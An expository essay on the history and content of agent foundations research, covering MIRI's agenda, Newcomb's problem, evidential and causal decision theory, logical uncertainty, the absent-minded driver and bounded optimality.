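# Agent foundations research between philosophy, economics and computer science

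## What agent foundations research is

Agent foundations is conceptual and mathematical research on what ideal reasoning, deciding and acting consist of. An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Most researchers in the field hope their work will help make advanced artificial intelligence safe. They work with definitions, thought experiments and proofs, and seldom run experiments. Their questions come from philosophy, economics, logic and computer science, but the field developed mostly outside universities, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and on internet forums.

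MIRI published its research agenda in 2014 and later added "Agent Foundations" to the title to distinguish it from a second agenda that it would pursue in parallel, according to a July 2016 note in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The term still has no fixed boundaries. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, an informal reference page, the original agenda also covered systems that tolerate their designers' mistakes and methods for giving them good goals, though some people probably mean only the most abstract part. In a dialogue on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, mattmacdermott, Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel use the term more broadly, for any conceptual and formal work towards understanding agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment (roughly, getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend). Decision theory, logical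 uncertainty and embedded agency are among the central topics under all of these definitions.

### Decision theory and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and preferences ought to choose. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

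The probabilities used to calculate an act's expected utility must depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who concludes that he shouldn't study for an exam, because studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail. He mistakenly treats his chance of passing as fixed, when studying raises it. The dependence can be evidential or causal. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, but the first toss has no causal influence on the second. Evidence and causal influence usually favor the same act, and decision theorists disagree about which to follow when they don't.

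The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which they do, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which proposes a third rule of choice alongside the two below, gives the case exact numbers. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice and gone away. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

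| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Write *a* for an act, *s* for a state of the world (here, the opaque box is full or empty), and U(*a*, *s*) for the value of doing *a* in state *s*. Then the expected value of an act is

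EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*a*, *s*),

where Σ means adding up over all the states and P(*s* | *a*) is the ordinary conditional probability of the state, given that the agent does *a*. With a 99% predictor the sums are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the first figure as $999,000 in one passage, but calculate it as $990,000 a little later.) The agent would still take one box with a much less accurate predictor, as long as the predictions were right more than 50.05% of the time.

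Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Its formula differs in one place:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(*a*)) × U(*a*, *s*).

The "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that one imagines setting the act by hand and lets only the effects of the act change with it. Everything else stays as it was, and that includes the predictor's forecast, because no choice made now can reach back and alter it. Call the probability that the opaque box is full *q*. It is the same *q* for both acts:

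- one box: *q* × $1,000,000
- two boxes: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. Causal decision theorists have several other ways of writing their formula, and these lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem.

The obvious argument for taking one box is that people who do so get rich. CDT's defenders accept this, but answer that the problem rewards irrational people and that any player, once the boxes are in front of her, would do better by taking both. Some also grant that a rational person who saw the problem coming would train herself beforehand to take one box, but hold that taking one box is still irrational.

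A problem for evidential decision theory (EDT) strengthens the case for causal decision theory (CDT). Suppose smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion gives people both a taste for smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. Someone who would enjoy smoking cannot protect herself by abstaining, so CDT recommends that she smoke. EDT recommends that she abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Evidential theorists can amend their rule so that it permits smoking, but, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, the amended rule also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

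Nozick found that people divided almost evenly on Newcomb's problem, and that many on each side thought the other side silly. When Martin Gardner put it to readers of *Scientific American* in 1973, their letters favored one box by 5 to 2, according to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002). Professional philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey cited in Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

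### Logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that the reasoner has not had time to work out, as when a shopper knows every price in her trolley but has not added them up. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), the MIRI research agenda, illustrates the problem with a box containing a complicated contraption that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory deals well with a person who does not know which contraption is in the box, but it has no way to describe a person who knows exactly which one it is and cannot work out where the ball will fall.

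The laws of probability assume logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner who obeys them knows every logical consequence of what she believes. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a truth of mathematics, and any statement logically implies a truth of mathematics, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. The reasoner must therefore be as sure about the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, so she must give the claim a probability of 1. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so she must give the claim a probability of 0. But someone who has not computed the digit and knows no quick way to guess it would sensibly say about 10%.

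The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted by the philosopher Ian Hacking, had already observed that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The usual defence of the probability laws, that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, doesn't resolve this difficulty. A bookmaker who has worked out that the digit is not a 7 can always sell a losing bet to a reasoner who gives 7 a probability of 10%. By that standard, only a reasoner who already knows all of mathematics is safe. *Logical Induction* (2016), a MIRI paper, relaxes the standard by counting only bets that come from a strategy a computer could carry out in reasonable time, and gives a method that settles on about 10% for late digits.

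### Embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the third strand with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses with the best results. He can hold the entire game in his head, and because his brain is not part of the game, he does not have to think about himself to play it.

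Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, with no controller or screen to mark where she stops and the world begins. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it in her head. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can alter herself, and parts of her can work against the rest. It is even hard to say what it means for her to choose. She will in fact do one thing, and what she does is itself a fact about the world, so it is unclear what she is comparing when she weighs that action against the alternatives.

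Embedded agency is the study of agents that, like Emmy, are part of the world they reason about. The standard theories of rational choice mostly describe agents like Alexei, who are outside it. Embedded agency overlaps with the other strands, since Demski and Garrabrant treat decision theory as one part of it and list logical uncertainty among the open problems of another part, which is about building world-models small enough to fit inside the world. Logical uncertainty arises there because an agent reasoning about a world that contains it will always have more consequences to work out than it has time for.

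### MIRI and its reasons

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Open Philanthropy, which investigated MIRI before recommending a $500,000 grant, says the institute's earlier work was mainly writing for the public, influencing intellectuals and co-hosting the Singularity Summit conference. In 2013 the institute changed its name to MIRI and turned to technical research. It was never large, and spent $1.65 million in 2015.

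It spent the money on puzzles like these because it did not think tests alone could justify trusting a highly capable AI system. Soares and Fallenstein expected AI systems to one day surpass humans in general reasoning and to end up in situations that no test had covered. They cite a program that was supposed to evolve an oscillator circuit but instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a crude radio, which picked up the oscillating signals of nearby computers. They argued that before designers could trust a far more capable system, they would need an exact statement of the problem it is meant to solve, and nobody had one for reasoning and acting in general.

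MIRI took computer chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the tree of possible moves and counter-moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description gave programmers an ideal to approximate. MIRI wanted an equivalent description for intelligence in general, and the three strands were places where the existing description seemed to be wrong or missing. A program may have to deal with copies of itself, or with others who predict it well, which puts it in something like Newcomb's problem. It will almost always be short of time to think, and it will run on hardware that is part of the world it acts on.

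The analogy only partly supports the argument. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that in many fields working applications came before the theory. They claim that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can cost lives, and one can accept that without accepting that these were the right pieces of theory.

They also chose their topics partly because other people were not working on them. A topic had to be tractable, useful for safety in particular, hard to hand over safely to AI systems, and "uncrowded". They considered program verification, the mathematical checking of software, crucial but left it out because it already had a lively research community. Some isolation from universities was therefore deliberate, but it was far from total. Philosophers had studied decision theory for decades and, as the agenda says, logicians had been assigning probabilities to sentences since the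 1950s.

### What an academic home supplies

An academic home is a department or established subfield that hires, trains and funds people to do a kind of work and referees their papers. Someone in an academic post is paid to work on a problem for years, and when they leave, the department may well look for a successor. Doctoral supervisors teach students the things about a subject that aren't written down, such as which problems are ready to be worked on, which methods have already failed and when to give up. When Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers to judge MIRI's output, they thought a graduate student would get substantially more done with supervision than without it.

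Open Philanthropy had trouble finding referees who knew the literature well enough to judge MIRI's research. It wanted outside reviews of several papers but could recruit only one reviewer for one of them, because so few people had the right background. More generally, it attributed the difficulty of assessing MIRI to the organization's unusual priorities and to work that did not always fall within any academic subfield. Most public funders consult referees before awarding grants, and Open Philanthropy expected MIRI's research to draw less money from traditional sources than most other work it might support.

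The claim that agent foundations had no academic home can mean three different things. One is that universities, journals or funders refused the work. Showing this requires evidence of a refusal, such as a rejected paper, a failed grant bid or a hostile referee's report. The reason for the refusal also matters, since rejecting a paper for a faulty proof is different from rejecting it because its topic is out of scope.

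Another possibility is that researchers posted their results on a forum and never submitted them to a journal, in which case the lack of a published verdict is no evidence of how good the work was. There are reasons to expect some of this. In the Alignment Forum dialogue, mattmacdermott treats it as an open question whether the field should become more like an ordinary academic one. He also thinks that many academics with relevant expertise may not know their work is connected to the field, and that no introductory text makes the case respectably enough for them to justify a project. Gietelink Oldenziel adds that academics take up a problem when it looks solvable with the methods they already have, which is less likely for problems chosen because they were neglected.

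The remaining claim is that the work had a partial place in universities. A conference may accept one paper from a programme whose other papers no venue will publish, and a journal may publish a theory that no department would hire someone to develop. In 2015, for example, MIRI's Benya Fallenstein and her co-author Ramana Kumar published a paper in the proceedings of Interactive Theorem Proving, an international computer science conference, while MIRI's research programme remained outside mainstream academia. Some strands may also have fared better than others. Philosophers already studied decision theory before MIRI existed, so the question for that strand is whether they accepted MIRI's version as part of their field.

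## Decision theory divides among three fields, 1954–2005

When MIRI took up decision theory, philosophers, economists and computer scientists had already studied it for decades. Broadly, a good paper in economics proved theorems about which choices are consistent with one another, a good paper in philosophy gave a rule that gets hard cases right, and a good paper in computer science gave a procedure that a real machine could run. All three fields started from expected utility theory, which Leonard Savage put into its best-known form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

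### Savage's axioms

Savage's agent faces a set of possible states of the world, and each act available to her has a definite outcome in each state. Carrying an umbrella, for example, keeps her dry if it rains and is a nuisance if it doesn't. She starts with preferences but no probabilities or utilities. For any two acts, she either prefers one or is indifferent.

Savage laid down seven axioms that an agent's preferences ought to satisfy. One requires them to form a ranking, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires her to ignore any state in which the two acts she is comparing have the same outcome. Savage illustrated the idea with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would. He should therefore buy it without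 waiting for the result.

From these axioms Savage derived a representation theorem, which is a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. He proved that there is exactly one way to assign probabilities to events, and essentially one way to assign utilities to outcomes, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher value of

EU(*f*) = Σ P(*f* leads to *o*) × U(*o*),

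where *f* is an act and the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. ("Essentially" because the zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.)

A simplified example shows how preferences determine probabilities and utilities. Suppose an agent can choose between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she is indifferent when 30 of the balls are red, her probability of rain is 0.3. To measure her utilities, give $0 the value 0 and $1,000 the value 1. If she is indifferent between $400 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, then $400 has a utility of 0.5. Savage couldn't assume an urn with known odds, because he was trying to derive probability, so one of his axioms requires enough possible states of the world to serve the same purpose.

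Economists commonly take utility to be only a summary of an agent's choices. On the usual account, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes it, an agent prefers X to Y if she would choose X when Y is available. If all her dispositions to choose satisfy certain formal constraints, some function assigns a higher number to whichever of two options she prefers, and economists treat that function as her utility function. On this reading, saying that she chose a holiday because it had the higher utility explains nothing, since having the higher utility just means that she would choose it.

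So Savage's theorem does not imply that anybody does the sums. It also doesn't establish that the axioms are the right ones, and the French economist Maurice Allais thought the sure-thing principle was wrong. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. With the utility of $0 set at 0, the choice of the certain million requires that

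0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million),

and the other choice requires the opposite, so no utility function fits both. Savage admitted that he had made the same choices when he first met the problem, but decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. Another response, which Schwarz also describes, is to distinguish outcomes more finely, so that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is a different and worse outcome than just getting nothing. That removes the conflict, but someone who may redescribe outcomes at will can make almost any set of choices obey the axioms.

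### The absent-minded driver

Economists also study whether an agent's plans are dynamically consistent, meaning that she still wants to follow them at each later stage. Most failures come from preferences that change over time, as when someone plans to start saving next year but prefers to spend when the time comes. In 1956 Robert Strotz proposed treating such a person as a series of separate selves, each doing the best it can given what the others will do. If an agent's preferences are stable and she never forgets what she knew or did, a plan that was best at the start remains best throughout.

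In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein considered a decision maker who forgets. In their example, a driver in a bar is planning his trip home. To get there, he must leave the highway at the second exit, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two intersections look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

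If he has to do the same thing for certain at every intersection, he can never get home. Always exiting gives him 0 and always driving on gives him 1, so he plans to drive on. But when he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be either one, so exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing and his preferences have not changed.

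Letting him choose at random doesn't help. Say he drives on with probability *p* whenever he comes to an intersection. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. (Tossing a fair coin would give him 1.25.) A driver who follows this plan on many nights will see the first intersection three times for every two times he sees the second, so on reaching one he should believe with probability 3/5 that it is the first. From the second intersection, driving on with probability *p* is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. His prospects now appear to be

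3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*),

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. By this reckoning, switching from 2/3 to 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But if he used 1/3 at every intersection, the whole trip would be worth only 1.

The revision continues. If he drives on with probability 1/3, he should be 3/4 sure that he is at the first intersection. The best value of *p* is then 1/2, which changes his belief again. The process settles at *p* = 4/9, so he exits with probability 5/9. This is the only rule he would not want to revise, and its expected payoff is about 1.19, less than that of the plan he made in the bar.

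Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between two ordinary principles. One is that a person shouldn't reconsider a good plan unless her information or preferences have changed. The other is that she should always maximise her expected payoff, given her current beliefs.

Part of the difficulty is how to calculate the 3/5. The driver could divide the probability of each complete trip equally among the intersections on it, instead of counting visits. The conflict remains either way, but Piccione and Rubinstein point out that dividing the probability this way exposes a person to a losing bet. Suppose a fair coin toss sends someone along a route with either one stopping point or two, and he can't tell the three stopping points apart. If he divides up the probability of each trip, he will think it 50% likely that he is on the short route. At every stop he will accept a bet that pays him $1.10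 if he is on the short route and costs him $1 if he is on the long one. But he makes the bet twice on the long route, so he loses 45 cents on average. If he counts visits, he will think the short route only 1/3 likely and turn the bet down.

The journal that published the paper, *Games and Economic Behavior*, printed several replies in the same issue. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was a paradox. They argued that the driver at an intersection controls only what he does there, and must take his behaviour at the other one as given. Suppose he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. His choices are worth:

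- exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- drive on now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

They are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had made this calculation in their original paper and proved that the best plan always passes the test.

Itzhak Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, reached the same plan by replacing the driver with two independent agents. He argued that economists should formulate such problems so that one decision point never represents two moments on the same path. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern reached it by assuming that the driver reconsiders his plan only at the first intersection. Barton Lipman instead described an assumption that leads the driver to exit with probability 5/9, namely that whatever rule he adopts now will also govern any intersection he meets later.

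Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) responded to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They found it odd that Aumann and his co-authors assumed a driver who changes his mind at one intersection has no evidence about what he will do at another that looks identical. They objected that Gilboa's version defines the problem away, since neither agent can control the other. It also allows an outcome in which one agent always exits and the other always drives on. That outcome is worth 2 on average, and a single driver could never achieve it.

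They concluded that several analyses were reasonable and that formal theorists could at most clarify the logic of each. They also agreed with the economist Ken Binmore that the matter would stay mysterious until someone produced satisfactory algorithmic models of decision-makers. The exchange was still productive by the standards of economics, because each reply fixed an assumption about what the driver controls and derived the behaviour that fits it, and nobody had to prove the assumption true.

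Another diagnosis from Piccione and Rubinstein was that Savage's theory assumes states do not depend on what the agent does, but whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he did at the first. Newcomb's problem challenges the same assumption, because the agent's choice is evidence about whether the opaque box is full.

### Test cases in philosophy

Nozick presented Newcomb's problem in 1969 as a conflict between two principles of choice. The first is to maximise expected utility by the evidential formula, and the second, dominance, is to choose an act that does better than the alternatives in every state. Each principle seems obviously right on its own, and philosophers have argued since about which to give up or qualify.

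In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed a causal version of expected utility. They replaced the probability of an outcome given an act with the probability of a conditional statement, "if I were to do this, that would happen". David Lewis gave another version in 1981. His agent is unsure which "dependency hypothesis" is true. Each hypothesis is a full account of how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does. She evaluates an act under each hypothesis and weights the results by how likely she thinks each hypothesis is, without counting the act as evidence for any of them. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that the box is full and will stay full whatever she does. Dependency hypotheses play the role of Savage's states, since nothing she does can affect which of them is true. Lewis thought that he and the other causal theorists had the same idea and differed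 mainly in how they formulated it.

Philosophers tested these rules much less on their axioms than on cases. Usually a critic described a case in which a rule gives a verdict that most readers will reject, and the rule's defenders then disputed the verdict or amended the rule. Gibbard and Harper discussed a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death is good at predicting where he will be and has already chosen a city on that basis. If he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to believe that Death is waiting there and that he would be safer in Damascus. If he decides to stay, he has reason to prefer Aleppo. Under causal decision theory (CDT), he keeps changing his mind, much as the absent-minded driver keeps revising his odds. Some causal theorists respond that an act is rational only if it is still the best one supposing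 the agent chooses it. Schwarz has proposed that when no act meets this condition, the agent should remain in a stable state of indecision, but he acknowledges that some problems have no such state.

Other cases count against evidential decision theory (EDT), or against the reasons people give for following it. Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that many of his undergraduates who wanted to take one box agreed that their reasoning would also apply if both boxes were transparent. EDT recommends taking both boxes in that version, since the agent can already see what is in them, so most of these students were not following EDT. They thought that being committed to taking one box would make the million more likely to be there.

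In 2004 the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in *Mind* that ideally rational agents need a capacity for "binding", which means committing their future selves to a plan. Christopher Meacham replied in 2010 that one might as well say they need a capacity to choose at random, which he thought plainly false. Schwarz endorsed the claim about randomising in a 2015 paper on the absent-minded driver.

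Schwarz adds another test case to the exchange about binding, Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are the same, but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if she found that the agent would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. Someone committed to taking one box in the original problem gets $1,000, while someone committed to taking both gets $1,001,000. Schwarz concludes that nobody can say which commitment pays better without knowing which problem is more likely to come up. A commenter on his post answered that people often reward others for being trustworthy in ordinary life, whereas almost nobody behaves like the demon. That seems a fair reply to the claim that the cases are on a par, though it relies on facts about the world rather than a general principle of rational choice.

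Philosophers dispute whether anyone ever faces Newcomb's problem. Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is an example. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players think alike, one player's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate, but doesn't cause it. EDT then recommends cooperating, while CDT recommends defecting. According to Schwarz, Arif Ahmed accepts versions of the prisoner's dilemma as the only realistic cases in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a book defending EDT. In a review of the 2018 essay collection *Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Jack Spencer suggests that other cases might arise in monetary policy and in elections.

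After half a century of debate, philosophers remain split. The 2020 survey by the philosophy index PhilPapers is the latest to ask about Newcomb's problem. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give 39% for two boxes, 31% for one and 31% for some other answer. (Respondents could choose more than one.) Of the 1,785 philosophers surveyed, 714 skipped the question or said they weren't familiar enough with it, more than for any other main question. Specialists lean more heavily towards CDT. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post breaking down the figures, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, though so small a sample gives only a rough estimate.

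### Computer scientists and the cost of thinking

Savage's agent and Lewis's agent both reason without spending any time or effort. A few philosophers objected to this assumption early on. In 1962 Jaakko Hintikka published *Knowledge and Belief*, a founding work of the logic of knowledge. In the version that became standard, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world she considers possible. That makes her logically omniscient, because logical truths hold in every possible world. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the laws of probability should bind a person only with respect to the implications she has recognised.

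Computer scientists needed an answer for practical reasons. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention security, where many systems are safe only because an attacker cannot find the factors of a very large number. The factors follow logically from the number, so a logically omniscient attacker would already know them. Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of describing an attacker who doesn't:

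- List the statements she knows, and leave out the factors. This approach dates from the 1970s.
- Let her consider "impossible worlds", in which the laws of logic can fail and the number can have different factors (Veikko Rantala, 1982).
- Require her to be aware of a statement as well as for it to be true in every world she considers possible (Ronald Fagin and Halpern, 1988).
- Give her an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "?" to each question, and count her as knowing a statement if the answer is "yes" (Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, 1994).

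Earlier researchers had proved that all four approaches can describe any finite set of known statements. Halpern and Pucella found that this equivalence depends on letting an agent consider no ordinary world possible. If she has to consider at least one possible, as she does once she assigns probabilities to worlds, the approaches are no longer equivalent. For instance, the awareness approach no longer allows her to know two contradictory statements, but a list can still contain both.

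Computer scientists had dropped the assumption that the agent is omniscient, but their models were too general to define good reasoning. A model that can describe any set of known statements sets no standard for which ones a reasoner with an hour to think should know, or how confident she should be about the rest.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian tried to set such a standard for action. The economist Herbert Simon had already argued that real decision-makers have limited time and powers of deliberation, and had studied agents who search until they find something good enough. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian objected that working out the best way to deliberate also takes computation, often more than the original problem. They proposed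 judging the agent's program instead of its individual acts or thoughts.

Formally, a perfectly rational agent has the best possible function *f* from everything it has perceived so far to an action:

*f*\* = the *f* that maximises V(*f*, **E**),

where V is the expected value of the results across a set of environments **E**. In chess no program can compute this function, because the clock runs out first. A bounded-optimal agent has the best program *l* among those that can run on its machine *M*:

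*l*\* = the *l* that maximises V(*l*, *M*, **E**).

Some program always meets this standard, even if nobody knows which one. Russell and Subramanian said they could not yet name the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory.

They turned to a simpler machine, which reads the address on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has several procedures for reading addresses, and the slower ones are more accurate. If the machine knows when the next letter will come, it does best to run the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If it doesn't, it may do better to run several in order and use the best answer it has when the letter arrives. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average, and the next letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds. Running only the most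 accurate one is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it finishes in time only 30% of the time. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Russell and Subramanian also proved two results of a kind that computer scientists particularly value. The first is that if a machine learns its procedures from enough examples, its expected reward will very probably be within ε + 2ε′ of the best possible, where ε is the error allowed in learning the procedures and ε′ is the error allowed in estimating how good they are. The second is a way to build a single program that works for any deadline. It runs programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, in turn. If the real deadline is *t* seconds, one of these programs was designed for a deadline between *t* and 2*t*, and the programs up to and including that one take less than 4*t* seconds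 in total. So on a machine four times as fast, the combined program does at least as well as one designed for the real deadline.

Russell and Subramanian claimed that artificial intelligence could usefully be defined as the study of bounded optimality, but added that this claim might not stand the test of time. They acknowledged that the agents they had built were very simple. Their framework also left out the situation that interested Nozick, because its environment responds only to what the agent does and so cannot include a predictor who inspects the agent's program and acts first.

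### Where the fields met

The three fields shared a conference, Theoretical Aspects of Reasoning about Knowledge (TARK), which first met in Monterey, California, in March 1986. Halpern edited the proceedings. According to *1st TARK 1986* in dblp, an index of computer science publications, Hintikka spoke about reasoning about knowledge in philosophy and Robert Moore about reasoning about knowledge in artificial intelligence. rankdblp, a listing site, also lists a talk by Robert Aumann on economics and one by Vardi on logical omniscience. The conference met about every two years, and by 1996 it had changed "Reasoning about Knowledge" in its title to "Rationality and Knowledge". Its topics include bounded rationality and reasoning with limited resources. Researchers interested in limited reasoners therefore had somewhere to present their work long before MIRI turned to research, though the conference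 could not offer them jobs or training.

The absent-minded driver was discussed at TARK in 1996, a year before the economics journal issue. dblp lists a session on imperfect recall at that meeting, with presentations by Piccione and Rubinstein and by Halpern. Judea Pearl, whose "do" notation is now one of the standard ways of writing CDT, spoke at the same meeting on causation, action and counterfactuals.

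Philosophers reached the same difficulty through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep, and a coin decides whether she will wake once or twice, with her memory of any earlier waking erased. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin chose the single waking? Elga argued for 1/3 in 2000 and Lewis for 1/2 in 2001. In Piccione and Rubinstein's bet about the short and long routes, counting visits gives 1/3 and dividing up the probability of each trip gives 1/2. The MaRDI mathematics portal lists *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver* among the works citing their paper, *On the interpretation of decision problems with imperfect recall*. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a later post on the internet forum LessWrong, worked from the version of the driver problem by Aumann and his co-authors.

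Game theorists and computer scientists also shared an interest in players with limited reasoning ability. If two unlimited reasoners play the prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, both defect throughout, because defecting is the better choice in the last round, therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that a largely cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines with a limited number of internal states relative to the length of the game. Russell and Subramanian counted this as a result about bounded optimality, since the players are in effect choosing programs.

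Even so, people who worked on the same problem usually wrote it up for their own field. The main differences were roughly these:

| Field | Question asked | Accepted form of result | Usual venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Which choices are consistent with one another and with an earlier plan? | A model with explicit assumptions, and a theorem about the behaviour that follows from them | Journals such as *Games and Economic Behavior* |
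| Philosophy | What ought an agent to choose, and why? | An argument that a rule handles the test cases and answers published objections | Journals such as *Mind* |
| Computer science | What can a reasoner with limited time and memory know or do? | A formal definition with an algorithm, or a proof of how close an algorithm comes to the best possible | Refereed conference proceedings such as TARK's, and journals |

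## Timeless and updateless decision theory on internet forums, 2006–2012

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver makes a good plan in the bar and then wants to abandon it on the road. Between 2006 and 2012 a small group of people, writing mostly on blogs and mailing lists, developed decision theories for an agent that would stick to such a plan. They were thinking mainly of computer programs. Their main results were timeless decision theory (TDT), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that became MIRI, and updateless decision theory (UDT), by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography.

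Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* traces UDT to an email that Dai sent to a mailing list in March 2006. Five weeks later MIT Press published *Good and Real* by Gary Drescher, a computer scientist. Drescher argued that an agent can sensibly choose an act for the sake of something the act does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, for example, she can take one box because the million would be there if she did. He later joined the online discussions.

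### Why Yudkowsky wanted a new theory

Yudkowsky's blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) argues against the majority of decision theorists, who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, on the grounds that rational agents should win. The predictor, whom he calls Omega, rewards people for what they choose, regardless of how they came to choose it. So if a person takes both boxes and then envies those who took one, she envies only their choice, which she could have made too.

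Yudkowsky quotes a reply to this from James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT. Joyce's character Rachel takes the $1,000 and admits that she would rather have been the type of person who refuses it. But she says that this is a wish for the options such people get, and that taking the money was right given the options she had. Joyce and Yudkowsky disagree about what Rachel could have done, because Joyce treats the contents of the box as part of her situation and Yudkowsky treats them as a result of the kind of choice she makes. Yudkowsky concedes that his post is not a knockdown argument against CDT.

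Yudkowsky also had a practical reason, based on his interest in programs that can rewrite themselves. A program that expects to face Newcomb's problem can easily commit itself to taking one box by changing its own code. If its designers had given it CDT, such a program would replace CDT with something else. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that a program would have no reason to replace, and he called this property reflective consistency.

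He said in the same post that he already had such a theory but had shelved it, because the write-up was turning into a small book and he was a very slow writer. He added that it would make a nice doctorate, and that getting it accepted as his thesis was pretty much what it would take for him to resume work on it.

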